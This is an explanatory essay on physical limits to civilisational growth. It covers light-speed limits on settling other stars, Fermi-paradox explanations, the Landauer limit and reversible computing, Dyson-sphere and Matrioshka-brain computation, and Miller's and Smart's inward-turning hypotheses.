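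Astronomers call the edge of the region we could still influence the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in deep images from the Hubble Space Telescope are already beyond it. We see them by light that left them long ago, but nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the region inside the horizon the affectable universe and works out what this limit means for the long-term future.

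The horizon is about 16 or 17 billion light years away, and the region inside it holds several billion galaxies' worth of stars. If distance were no obstacle, energy demand growing 2 percent a year would need the output of all of them about 1,100 years after using up our own galaxy. But reaching them would take billions of years. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) models the spread as a sphere whose frontier moves at a constant speed below that of light, with each settled galaxy sending ships to every other galaxy within range. With a constant frontier speed, growth is at most cubic, as before.

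### Using a star without living there

The calculation so far assumes that people use each star's energy near the star. They could instead beam it home, as in proposals for solar power satellites. But collectors have to reach the star before its energy can travel back, so the region that supplies the home system can expand at no more than half the speed of light. This halves the limiting radius, to 150 light years at 1 percent growth and 75 at 2 percent.

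Shipping materials home would be harder. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Keith Wiley (2011) points out that the resources people need weigh far more than the people do, so it always takes less energy to move the people to the resources. Unlike mining asteroids, using matter around other stars does seem to require living near it.

Robots could use the energy of other stars without any human colonies, although the speed of light limits robots just as it limits people. A star's energy could run computers on the spot, and only the results would need to travel. Wiley discusses probes that build copies of themselves from local materials, so the home system would need to supply only the first few. He adds that if a civilisation's members were themselves computers, sending probes would be the same as sending settlers.

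### Population, from von Hoerner to the light cage

The light-speed limit first came up in arguments about overcrowding. Von Hoerner, who credits the idea to a private remark by the radio astronomer Frank Drake, imagined a civilisation with perfect technology whose population grows by 2 percent a year and which settles every habitable planet it can reach to relieve crowding. Once the settled region had a radius of 150 light years, it would have to expand at the speed of light to keep up with population growth. He estimated that a sphere of that size holds 500,000 stars and 30,000 habitable planets, which the population would fill in about 500 years, so emigration would only postpone overcrowding.

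The star count looks about ten times too high. Wiley counts 52 stars within 15 light years of Earth, and at that density there would be about 52,000 within 150 light years. Fewer planets would fill up sooner, in about 400 years instead of 500, which strengthens von Hoerner's point. Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeat the calculation with slower population growth, 0.87 to 1.23 percent a year, and find a limit 70 to 100 parsecs (roughly 230 to 330 light years) away.

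Von Hoerner doubted that any civilisation would get that far. In 1972 Earth was gaining 200,000 people a day, so holding the population level by emigration would have meant launching that many to other stars every day. He also thought that medicine, which lets populations grow, would always come long before the nuclear engineering that starships need, so every civilisation would have to control its numbers at home first. Population growth has since slowed without emigration from Earth, which supports him on that point. He suggested that civilisations which had stopped growing might avoid stagnation by talking to one another, so that their expansion would be "mental, not physical."

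In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that settlers travelling at a tenth of light speed would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Since none are here, he concluded that no other civilisation exists in the galaxy. Newman and Sagan replied in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978; published in a journal in 1981) that exponential growth always overtakes the available space, so any society that lasts must keep its population growth low. They then asked how fast such a society would spread.

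Their mathematics comes from ecology, where similar equations describe how animals disperse. Each world's population grows until it reaches what the world can support and then stops. Filled worlds have no resources to spare for starships, so only worlds near the frontier send out settlers. The number of settlers is then proportional to the frontier's surface area, which grows as the two-thirds power of the total population *N*. This gives

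d*N*/d*t* ∝ *N*^(2/3), so *N* ∝ *t*³

If every settled world sent out ships, the number of settlers would be proportional to the total population, which would grow exponentially. Newman and Sagan attribute that assumption to an earlier model by Eric Jones and reject it. In their own model, the frontier of settlement moves slowly and steadily. They calculated that settlers from the nearest civilisation would have reached Earth only if that civilisation had lasted at least 30 million years, or 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe, if its population did not grow at all.

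A colony that started with 20 TW and grew its energy use by 2 percent a year would use all the light of a Sun-like star within about 1,530 years. If the settlement frontier crossed the galactic disc at light speed for 50,000 years, only about 6 percent of the settled systems would be younger than that. Even with the galaxy settled, nearly everyone would therefore live in a system where energy use had already stopped growing.

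The engineer Colin McInnes gave the limit its best-known name, the "light cage", in 2002. As Wiley explains, McInnes pictured a population that starts on Earth, grows by 1 percent a year and expands just fast enough to avoid becoming more crowded. The required speed reaches the speed of light at a radius of 300 light years, after about 8,000 years. This is longer than Nachtrieb and Smith's 4,360 years because McInnes began with a sphere the size of Earth and treated all of space as habitable, while they counted only stars. The radius is the same in both calculations because it doesn't depend on the starting size.

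Wiley repeated the calculation with a frontier at 5 percent of light speed and got a cage of only 15 light years, which the population fills after about 7,000 years. That cage is a twentieth the size of the one for a frontier at light speed, but it fills only about a thousand years sooner. Ships might reach everything in a cage this small directly from home, so the first wave of settlers could fill it at once.

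McInnes thought that crowding would then rise until society collapsed everywhere, perhaps leaving it too poor to try again, unless growth had levelled off in time. The geometry shows that growth must slow, but not that society must collapse. Wiley argues that so few people could travel between stars that one system's overcrowding could hardly burden its neighbours. To put ever more pressure on the frontier, the crowded centre would have to launch exponentially more starships. He compares colonies to Easter Island, which was so remote that its collapse harmed no other Polynesian island.

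### The sustainability solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that extraterrestrial civilisations may not have reached us because exponential growth is hard to sustain. The usual reasoning behind the paradox, they argue, assumes that civilisations grow exponentially. On Earth, populations that grow this way often use up their resources and decline, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, live for long periods without such growth. If the same holds elsewhere, fast-growing civilisations would collapse, perhaps after spreading widely, and those that last would grow too slowly to have reached us. The absence of visitors would then be evidence against exponentially expanding civilisations, but only weak evidence against slower-growing ones.

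*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) places this proposal among the most promising answers to Fermi's question for researchers in the environmental humanities because, unlike other answers, it examines an economic assumption. The essay links the proposal to ecological economics, which studies the economy as part of a finite natural world. Haqq-Misra and Baum don't draw on that literature.

Haqq-Misra and Baum's explanation has a gap, because a civilisation can spread without growing exponentially. The passage they quote from Hart describes a frontier advancing at a constant tenth of light speed, which gives cubic growth, the kind the light-speed limit allows. So a civilisation that gave up exponential growth could still cross the galaxy on Hart's schedule. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a slow-growing civilisation could colonise space, and say only that it need not have filled the galaxy yet.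 But the galaxy is so old that the pace would have to be extremely slow. A frontier moving at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second, would cross the disc in under 2 billion years, and the disc is about 10 billion years old. Slow growth therefore explains why nobody has arrived only if civilisations also pause for very long periods, stop altogether or are young.

### Filling a galaxy without growth

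Wright and colleagues work out how long settlers would take to fill a galaxy under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The ships travel at a ten-thousandth of light speed, roughly the speed of existing probes, and can travel at most about 33 light years. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and technology never improves.

Expansion still succeeds because the stars move. Newman and Sagan treated them as fixed, which is reasonable over short periods or when ships are fast. Over 100,000 years, however, neighbouring stars drift apart about as fast as these ships can fly, so each settled star carries its colony away from home and past unsettled stars. Wright's group compares the process to the mixing of a gas. A few stars that cross the disc on unusual orbits could also speed up passing ships with their gravity. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* similarly finds that, where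 stars lie close together, the fastest-moving stars determine the speed of the frontier when ships are slow or rarely launched.

Wright's group concludes that a single civilisation would fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years, even if no settled world's population or energy use grew once the colony matured. Sustainable living would help, in their view, because long-lived colonies have more time to launch ships. Colonies could launch them for reasons other than shortage. The estimate assumes that slow ships can keep their passengers or cargo viable for 100,000 years or more, and that enough colonies survive and keep launching.

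Even in the faster case, power would rise from one star's output to a galaxy's at an average of about 0.000025 percent a year. At that rate, humanity's energy use would take nearly 3 million years to double.

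## Computronium and computers the size of a planetary system

A civilisation that can't reach new stars fast enough to keep its energy use growing may still do more with the energy it has. People have done this most successfully in computing. If a civilisation uses power *P* for computing and each operation takes energy *ε*, it performs *P*/*ε* operations a second. Computation can therefore grow at constant power as long as *ε* keeps falling.

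Most of the growth in computing since 1950 has come from falling energy per operation. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, compares ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, with El Capitan, the world's top-ranked supercomputer through 2025. Energy per operation fell by a factor of about 5 trillion between the two, while humanity's total power use rose about sixfold.

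The end point of this trend is called computronium. In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus described "programmable matter", a mass of tiny computing elements that fill a space and exchange signals only with their neighbours. They wanted to use it to simulate physical objects. Writers now use "computronium" more loosely for any matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. Nobody has a design for it, so estimates of what it could do start from physical limits.

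### The least heat an erased bit can give off

In a 1949 lecture the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every elementary step of a computation must turn some minimum energy into heat, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025). In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this holds only for steps that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three combinations. Resetting a stored bit to 0 also loses information, because the result is the same whatever the bit was before.

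The laws that govern atoms don't let information disappear. If the computer no longer holds it, it has passed into something that nobody keeps track of, such as the random motion of molecules, and that means heat. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the general rule. A step that takes *n* equally likely states to *m* equally likely states releases at least

*kT* ln(*n*/*m*)

Erasing one bit reduces two possible states to one, so it releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature, and a hundred times less at 3 K.

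Experimenters have come close to the limit by pushing a microscopic bead into one of two wells, which sets a bit. The more slowly they pushed, the closer the heat released came to *kT* ln 2.

The minimum energy a computation needs depends on the temperature at which its heat finally leaves. Refrigerating a chip to 3 K doesn't help if the refrigerator releases the heat into a room at 300 K. Gurses shows that the work of pumping the heat brings the total energy use back to at least the 300 K minimum. A computer in deep space could radiate directly to the sky, but radiation left over from the early universe keeps the sky at 2.7 K, so the lowest practical temperature is about 3 K unless a civilisation waits for the universe to cool.

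Smaller parts don't lower the limit either. Erasing a random bit takes the same minimum energy whether the bit is stored in a switch, a molecule, an atom or the spin of a nucleus. Miniaturisation has saved energy by reducing the waste in large switches, and it will stop saving energy once that waste is gone.

### How far today's chips are from the limit

Comparing a chip with the limit requires converting its operations into operations on single bits. Gurses counts each switching of a logic gate as one such operation. When the number of switchings is unpublished, he counts each bit of the result instead, so a calculation with 64-bit numbers counts as 64 operations.

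The semiconductor industry's roadmap puts the energy of one switching operation at 0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules in 2023, about 230,000 times the limit at 300 K. Other published figures range from 11,000 times the limit for a bare transistor to about a million times for a practical circuit with its wiring. Whole machines are much further above it. El Capitan draws 29.7 million watts and performs 1.81 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second on 64-bit numbers. That is 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit of result, or 90 million times the limit. By the same count, a server with eight of Nvidia's widely used H200 AI chips uses about 28 million times the limit.

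Much of the difference in energy use between a single switch and a whole computer comes from the number of switches needed for each result. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that Nvidia's H100 chip has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit calculation it performs per clock tick. A circuit that only multiplies two 16-bit numbers needs perhaps 4,800. The H100's other transistors handle other number formats, control the calculation or move data.

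Ho and colleagues also estimate how efficient conventional chips could become. A reliable switch needs ten to a hundred times more energy than the Landauer limit, and charging the wires between switches takes additional energy. Their central estimate is that these chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. Even then, they would use nearly 20,000 times the Landauer limit for each bit of a result. The estimate excludes designs that recover energy instead of discarding it.

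The time formula used for energy also works here. If the energy per operation falls by a factor *F*, constant power can support computation growing at rate *r* for ln(*F*)/*r* years:

| Improvement | Factor | 2 percent a year | 15 percent a year | 42 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips reach their estimated best | 200 | 265 years | 35 years | 13 years |
| One gate reaches the limit at 300 K | 230,000 | 615 years | 82 years | 30 years |
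| A gate and its wiring reach the limit | 1 million | 690 years | 92 years | 33 years |
| A whole supercomputer reaches the limit | 90 million | 915 years | 122 years | 44 years |

The last column accounts for the growth of computation, which has been faster than the 15 percent growth in electricity use that Nachtrieb and Smith assume. Computations per joule have also doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, which is 27 percent a year. Adding the 15 percent growth in electricity use gives about 42 percent. If demand for computation kept up that pace, a millionfold gain in efficiency would offset only a generation of growth.

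Efficiency may also improve too slowly to offset growth in computation. The industry's roadmap projects that the energy of a gate will fall from 0.65 to 0.33 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules between 2023 and 2033, or about 7 percent a year. At that pace, a gate would take nearly 180 years to reach the limit. Better designs could save more energy, but if computation grew by 15 percent a year, it would probably need more power every year long before efficiency gains ran out.

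### Computing without erasing

Since the limit applies to erasing information, a computer that erased nothing could in principle go below it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run entirely on steps that lose no information (Seth Lloyd, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, 2000).

The standard example of a reversible logic gate is named after Toffoli, one of the inventors of programmable matter. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Sending the outputs through the gate again restores the inputs, so no information is lost. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. With other inputs fixed, the gate can perform a NOT or copy a bit, and these three operations are enough for any computation.

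An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and later drains the charge, losing the energy as heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply, so the same energy can be reused in later operations.

Reversible computing has several drawbacks. The Toffoli gate produces an AND along with two other, unneeded bits, and these leftovers pile up over a long computation. Erasing them would release the heat that the design was meant to avoid. The computer therefore has to copy out its answer and run the calculation backwards to clear them, which roughly doubles the number of steps. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program for designing reversible circuits, counts the extra wires, leftover outputs and backward steps as drawbacks to set against the energy saved. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026),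 the circuits also tend to take up more space on a chip than the conventional ones they replace.

Reversible chips also save the most energy when they run slowly. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use by a factor of four. The chip does half as much work in the same time, and each operation takes half the energy, so two chips at half speed do the work of one at full speed for half the power. This approach suits running AI models, because many processors can work on parts of the problem at once. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), chips running slowly enough might also need less cooling, so builders could pack them closer together.

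However, cutting the energy per operation a thousandfold by running chips more slowly takes a thousand times as many chips to maintain the same total computing speed. Ordinary transistors also leak a little current even when idle, so a slower chip loses more energy to leakage per operation, and at very low speeds the leakage cancels the saving.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation when the company tested it in August 2025, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors, at 500 million cycles a second, of 1.41 for the chip's adding circuit, which matches the 30 percent saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. Earley told eeNews Europe, for *Vaire tips reversible resonator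 circuit*, that the company had deliberately kept the chip's logic simple and would concentrate on logic in the second chip. In April 2026 the technology was still a proof of concept and not yet a commercial product, as Peddie reported in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

A 30 percent energy saving offsets 17 years of growth in computation at 2 percent a year, or a little over two years at 15 percent. The result matters more as evidence that energy recovery works on an ordinary silicon chip at a useful speed.

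Superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance, use much less energy. One kind uses 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switching element at 4.2 K, which is half the Landauer limit at room temperature and about 35 times the limit at 4.2 K. But on Earth, large cooling plants use about 230 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, and small ones use far more. Gurses estimates that, with cooling included, such circuits use 30 to 30,000 times the room-temperature limit, still much less than an ordinary gate.

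Even a reversible computer must use some energy to correct errors, because detecting and removing a wrong bit requires an erasure. If one operation in a billion goes wrong, the computer needs at least one erasure per billion operations. Reversible computing could then perform up to a billion times as many operations per joule as the Landauer limit allows for irreversible computing, enough for another 1,040 years of growth at 2 percent a year, or 138 years at 15 percent. With slow-running chips, however, the extra growth would require ever more hardware, so a civilisation confined to one planet would run short of material instead of energy.

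### Matrioshka brains

A civilisation that had made its computers efficient could still give them more power, up to the whole output of its star. Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) proposed surrounding a star with shells of computers, nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell would collect starlight, compute with it and radiate the waste heat outwards. The next shell would run on that heat and radiate its own waste heat at a lower temperature to the shell beyond. The outermost shell could be almost as cold as the sky. Bradbury thought that civilisations would inevitably build such machines if the universe was old enough.

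The Landauer limit caps how many bits a computer of this kind can erase each second. Erasing one bit at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would allow at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. At 3 K the ceiling would be a hundred times higher, about 10⁴⁹. If all the world's data centres matched El Capitan's efficiency, their 55 billion watts would power about 2 × 10²³ bit operations a second.

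Bradbury estimated 10⁴² operations a second. He assumed that each would take 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the figure for a proposed mechanical computer with parts a few atoms across. This energy is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 K.

### Nested shells and the best temperature

Jason Wright tested the idea in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). He treated a Dyson sphere as a heat engine that runs on starlight and spends everything on computing at the Landauer limit. The number of operations a second is then

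*r* = (4/3) × *L*/(*kT* ln 2) × (1 − *T*/*T*ₛ)

*L* is the star's output, *T* the temperature at which the sphere radiates, and *T*ₛ the temperature of the star's surface. The last bracket is the largest share of the starlight's energy that any engine could use, about 95 percent for a sphere at 300 K around a star like the Sun. Erasing bits creates entropy, and the factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same heat would by flowing into a solid or a gas at the same temperature. For the Sun and 300 K, the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ operations a second, close to the simple estimate.

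The formula also shows that nesting shells gains nothing at the limit. Leaving out the constants, a single shell at temperature *T*₂ computes at a rate of

1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*ₛ

If an inner shell is added at a higher temperature *T*₁, it contributes 1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*ₛ, and the outer shell, which now runs on the inner shell's heat, contributes 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁. The terms in *T*₁ cancel, so the total is the same as for the outer shell alone. The inner shell only moves some of the work closer to the star, and it needs its own collectors, radiators and steering. Wright finds that the inner shell lowers the total if the engines are not perfectly efficient.

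Nested shells do help computers that work far above the limit. These computers need a fixed amount of energy per operation whatever their temperature, so an outer shell can run more operations on useful energy extracted from the inner shell's waste heat. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could together use 3.6 times the star's output, because the same energy passes through each shell in turn. Nested shells therefore made sense for the less efficient computers Bradbury assumed, but the advantage would disappear as the computers approached the limit.

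The best temperature depends on whether the civilisation is short of energy or of building material. With unlimited material, the best sphere is as large and cold as possible, since erasures cost less at low temperatures. But the radiating area has to grow enormously to shed the same power at a lower temperature, and Wright finds that the rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of the sphere's mass:

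*r* ∝ *M*^(1/4)

Doubling the shell's mass raises its rate of computation by about 20 percent, so doubling the rate takes 16 times the mass. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly one Earth mass. The Sun's planets together have about 450 times that mass. Using all of it to make the shell larger would multiply its rate of computation by about 4.6, enough for 76 years of growth at 2 percent a year.

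A very small amount of material is best placed as close to the star as the machinery can survive, because the stronger light there more than makes up for the extra energy each operation needs at a higher temperature. Wright therefore expects real Dyson spheres to be warm or hot. They would also have to be swarms. His earlier paper *Dyson Spheres* (2020) calculates that a rigid shell ten metres thick would buckle under the star's gravity unless its material were about a billion times stiffer than any known material.

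The astronomer Michael Garrett accepts Wright's formulas but doubts that material would be scarce. His *Slysh haloes* (2026) proposes swarms of thin film far from the star, where sunlight keeps them at only 5 to 28 K. A long-lived civilisation short of energy would care about how much computation it got from each joule, and a joule allows thirty times as many bit erasures at 10 K as at 300 K. Garrett assumes film of 5 grams per square metre, which is within the range of existing solar sails. Computing at 12 K with all the power humanity now uses would take about 4 × 10¹³ kilograms of film, a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet, spread over about 17 times Earth's surface area. Using the Sun's whole output at that temperature would take 0.4 of Jupiter's mass.

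The dispute depends on how much each square metre of working computer would weigh. Garrett's figure of 5 grams covers the film, and he allows that supporting structures would add to it. At 100 grams, a swarm that used all the Sun's output would have a mass of about 8 Jupiters, several times that of all the planets. There seems to be enough material for small, cold swarms at either figure, but there may not be enough for one that used the star's whole output.

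Cold computers would also be slow to coordinate. According to Gurses, a sphere that radiates 10²⁶ watts at 300 K has a radius of 1.3 × 10¹¹ metres, a little less than the distance from Earth to the Sun, and light crosses it in about 14 minutes. At 3 K the radius is 2.3 × 10¹⁵ metres and a message takes about six months to cross. Such a machine could work on an enormous number of separate problems, but its parts could hardly work together quickly on a single one.

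### A kilogram at the limits of physics

The Landauer limit says how much a given power can do. Lloyd instead asked how much a given mass could do, and imagined an "ultimate laptop" weighing one kilogram and filling one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how fast any system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with average energy *E* can perform at most

2*E*/(π*ħ*)

operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The total energy of a kilogram, by *E* = *mc*², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd estimates its memory from the number of states the matter could be in and gets about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

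Although these figures put a litre of matter ahead of a computer that erases bits with the Sun's entire power, the comparison is misleading because Lloyd's operations are reversible and the energy that drives them stays in the machine. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of about a thousand for a parallel computer and by a billion for a serial one.

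Nobody knows how to build anything like this. Almost all the energy of an ordinary computer is in the mass of its atoms, where it can't be used for computation. Reaching Lloyd's figures would mean turning the whole kilogram into radiation at about 600 million degrees, a state he compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and controlling every part of it. Existing computers also use billions of electrons to hold each bit, which wastes capacity but makes the bit stable.

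Heat is an even harder problem. Lloyd assumes that the laptop removes errors by radiating them from its surface. Even with fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, a laptop the size of a milk carton would need a throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd also gives a limit for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each held a bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, as many as 10²⁰ El Capitans. This is the closest thing to a specification for computronium, but it has the same problem with heat. A kilogram that could shed 1,000 watts at 300 K could erase about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second. At full speed, it could therefore tolerate only one error or erasure in every 30 million billion operations.

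Getting data in and out would also take time. At a trillion bits a second, reading even 10²³ bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years.

### How much growth fits at home

Starting from today's data centres and El Capitan's efficiency, computing could grow by a factor of 90 million through efficiency alone before it reached the Landauer limit at 300 K. Without leaving Earth, it could grow by a further factor of about 93,000 if it used all of the 5,100 TW that would warm the planet by 3 degrees. Together these would support about 1,490 years of growth at 2 percent, 198 years at 15 percent or 71 years at 42 percent.

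Going from there to the Sun's whole output would add about 1,250 years at 2 percent growth, 167 years at 15 percent or 60 years at 42 percent. If the civilisation wants computation rather than energy itself, more of its possible growth therefore lies on Earth than in the rest of the solar system. Growth would still end, because at constant power a computer that erases bits reaches a fixed maximum, and one that avoids erasing them needs more and more hardware.

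Building a Matrioshka brain would require expanding into space, since it would take at least a planet's mass of material and all of a star's light. Even without a shortage of energy, a civilisation might move its computers to the outer solar system for efficiency, because they could shed heat at 12 K there but not on Earth. As with data centres in orbit, none of this would require people to live in space.

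## Virtual worlds and the transcension hypothesis

A civilisation could physically do far more computing at home than it does now, but that alone gives it no reason to stay there. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks people will turn inward because virtual worlds are more enjoyable than real space. The futurist John Smart thinks intelligence everywhere develops inward, much as an embryo develops into an adult.

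### Miller's Great Temptation

Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that aliens haven't contacted us because they are addicted to computer games. He wrote the essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors for a dangerous idea.

Miller starts with how evolution shapes desire. Natural selection favours animals that leave many surviving descendants, but an animal can't track that directly, so it evolves to want things that used to go along with reproductive success, such as tasty food and attractive mates. He calls these cues of fitness.

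Technology can supply the cues that normally signal evolutionary success without the success itself. Soda is cheaper than fresh fruit juice, watching the sitcom *Friends* takes less effort than maintaining friendships, and filming a story about colonising the galaxy is much easier than colonising it. Miller thinks this "fitness-faking" technology improves faster than people's resistance to it. In his account, people then give more of their time and money to pleasure and less to their children, and the species gradually dies out. He calls this the Great Temptation and suspects that every technological species faces it.

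Miller's claim about fitness cues should hold on other planets, since any evolved animal would have to rely on such cues. But it need not hold for machines, because builders can choose a machine's goals. People absorbed in games could still send robots to mine asteroids or launch solar collectors, perhaps to power the games. Miller's argument therefore counts more against colonisation by evolved beings than against expansion in general.

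His evidence that humanity is already giving in is weak. He notes that most inventions around 1900 were physical things such as cars and aeroplanes, while the top patent recipients in 2005 were electronics firms such as IBM, Canon and Samsung. But those firms' chips and computers also ran banks, factories and spacecraft. Falling birth rates fit his argument better, and he argues that even the printing press lowered them by giving people novels to read instead of having children. But contraception, women's education and lower child mortality also explain much of the fall.

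Readers of Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2007), a blog post on Miller's essay, objected that he had mistaken a passing trend in one culture for a universal law. One thought the next generation would more likely rebel against such a trend than continue it. Another suggested that minds running on computers could alter themselves to enjoy achieving things instead of endlessly stimulating their own pleasure.

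### Those who resist

Miller himself gives a reason to think the temptation would not last. Personality is partly inherited, so some families would resist it better than others and have more children. Over generations, their descendants would become more self-controlled and practical and come to dislike virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. He thinks religious fundamentalists and activists against consumerism already behave this way. He writes that these "practical-minded breeders" will inherit the Earth, and that similar aliens may have inherited a few other planets.

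Suppose the tempted majority has 1.5 children per woman. Its population then shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year and halves roughly every 60 years. Suppose also that one person in a thousand belongs to a group that resists and grows by 1 percent a year. The two groups are equal in size after

ln(999)/0.021 ≈ 330 years

World population by then is about 430 million. The resisters alone reach today's 8 billion after about 690 years. On these assumptions, the temptation interrupts growth for several centuries, a very short time compared with the millions of years settlers would take to cross the galaxy.

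The result depends on how many of the resisters' children stay. Growth of 1 percent a year takes about 2.8 children per woman. If a quarter of those children left for the virtual worlds, the group would stop growing. Miller would answer that the more susceptible children are the ones who leave, so a smaller share would leave in later generations. That works if resistance is strongly heritable, which he assumes but doesn't show.

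The survivors might not be expansionists either. Miller expects them to value environmental stewardship as well as large families, and these values conflict once the planet is full. The survivors would also need advanced technology to leave, and one reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that the societies Miller admires for their devotion to children are not the ones building spaceships.

### How much energy a virtual world needs

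Today's virtual entertainment uses far less energy than many of the activities it could replace. A return flight from London to New York burns roughly 12 billion joules of fuel per passenger, more energy than a 300-watt games console and television use in seven years at four hours a day. Someone who travelled only in games would still need food, housing and medical care, but could use much less than the 11,000 watts that an average person in a rich country uses.

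A shrinking population would also need less energy. If it shrank by 1.1 percent a year, energy use per person would have to grow by 1.1 percent a year to keep the total constant. The energy demand of Miller's tempted species would therefore probably fall as it died out.

The answer could change if the simulations became much richer. If each of 10 billion people used as much computing as El Capitan, a supercomputer that draws 29.7 million watts, the simulations would need about 300,000 TW at El Capitan's present efficiency. That is more than all the sunlight Earth intercepts. Chips 200 times as efficient, about the best Ho and colleagues expect from conventional designs, would cut this to about 1,500 TW, roughly 75 times what humanity uses now. At the Landauer limit, each person's simulation would need only a third of a watt.

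Nobody knows how much computation a satisfying virtual world would take. Human senses limit the amount, because a picture sharper than the eye can see looks no better. A simulation can also leave out whatever nobody is looking at. For users with ordinary bodies, demand for computation could therefore level off, as demand for lighting did.

That ceiling disappears if the users themselves run on computers. Larrey and Puleio consider such civilisations when they examine stories about mind uploading as a possible answer to the Fermi question. A civilisation of this kind could copy its members or run them faster. A mind running a thousand times faster on the same hardware design would need at least a thousand times the power. The pursuit of pleasure would limit the civilisation's energy use only if its members also limited their numbers and speed.

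### Barrow's inward scale

In his 1998 book *Impossibility*, the cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the size of the smallest things they can control, whereas Kardashev ranked them by how much power they use. The table shows Barrow's levels, with approximate sizes from the philosopher Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013).

| Barrow level | What the civilisation can manipulate | Approximate size |
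|---|---|---|
| I | Objects of its own size | 1 metre |
| II | Genes | 10⁻⁷ metres |
| III | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ metres |
| IV | Individual atoms | 10⁻¹¹ metres |
| V | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ metres |
| VI | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ metres |
| Omega | The structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ metres |

Gurses puts humanity at level V because laboratories can control the spin of a single nucleus. By his criterion, control of single electrons also puts humanity at level VI, although Barrow disagreed.

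According to Centauri Dreams, Vidal argues that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The observable universe is about 10²⁷ times the size of a person, while the smallest length in the table is 10³⁵ times smaller than a person. But counting powers of ten doesn't show that each scale has anything useful to build with. Physicists know of no structure between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻³⁵ metres.

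Reaching smaller scales can also take more energy, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out with the example of particle accelerators. To probe a distance *d*, a particle needs an energy of roughly

*E* ≈ *ħc*/*d*

Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. At 10⁻¹⁸ metres, the energy is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which accelerators can supply. At 10⁻³⁵ metres, it is 3 billion joules for a single particle, about the energy in 90 litres of petrol. Some kinds of control, such as turning a nucleus's spin, take very little energy. But a civilisation that wanted to rearrange matter at the smallest scales might have to move up Kardashev's scale as well as Barrow's.

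### Smart's transcension hypothesis

Smart presented the idea at a Royal Society conference in 2010 and published it two years later in *The transcension hypothesis*. He proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", where it packs ever more computation into less space, time, energy and matter. The process ends in conditions like those of a black hole, and the civilisation may leave our universe. Ćirković treats this as a version of a much older answer to the Fermi question by the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, in which advanced civilisations become something we wouldn't recognise as a civilisation.

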